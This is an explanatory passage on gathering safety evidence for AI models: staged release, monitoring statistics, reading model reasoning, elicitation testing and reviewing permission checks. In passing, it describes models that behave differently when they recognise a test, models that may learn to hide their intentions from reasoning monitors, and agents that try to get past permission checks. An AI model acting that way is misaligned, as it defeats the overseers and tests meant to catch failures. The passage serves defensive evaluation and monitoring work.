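A staged release measures real use instead of forecasting it. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 0.003 percent of conversations and the developer needs five days to notice and correct it. If the model is released to everyone and has 10 million conversations a day, about 1,500 would go wrong. If it gets only 1 percent of that traffic, about 15 would. But at 1 percent, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear only about once in 100 days, so staging is unlikely to catch it.

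Staged release is especially good at revealing the new uses a model attracts, because early users will begin to try them. It also helps with models that may behave differently when they recognize a test, because the developer observes real conversations and can compare them with its forecasts. But the early users need to resemble the later ones. Software enthusiasts may not ask what hospital staff will ask, and attackers may wait until more people have access.

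Jones and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with their extrapolation. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the service can run before the risk becomes too high. Each week's traffic would update the forecast, so changes in use would affect it less.

Weekly checks that each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one in a year, so Zhao says continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions. Monitoring also comes too late when even one failure is unacceptable, and it misses what agents do before release unless the developer monitors training and evaluation in the same way.

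### Evidence other than tests of ordinary use

At Sizewell B, regulators wanted the code reviewed as well as tested. The same evidence isn't available for a language model, because nobody can review its weights line by line.

A model's written reasoning can reveal an intention even if the resulting action looks harmless. This can help in testing agents and models that suspect they are being tested, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

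Testers can also try hard to produce the behaviour, for example by optimising prompts or retraining a copy of the model. If they fail, they have some reason to think that ordinary users and attackers won't produce it either, however often they make each kind of request. The method is therefore useful for rare failures, attackers and some new uses. But Jones et al. point out that it can find behaviour too rare to matter, and can miss real dangers if testers search in the wrong place.

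Engineers can examine the restrictions around a model more thoroughly than any other part of the system. A permission check is usually an ordinary program with a short specification, and its programmers can review it line by line, as the Cleanroom teams did with their own code. Testers can also run it on hundreds of thousands of random requests. They should include requests that agents have made while trying to get past the check, because the model determines which requests the check receives and how often.
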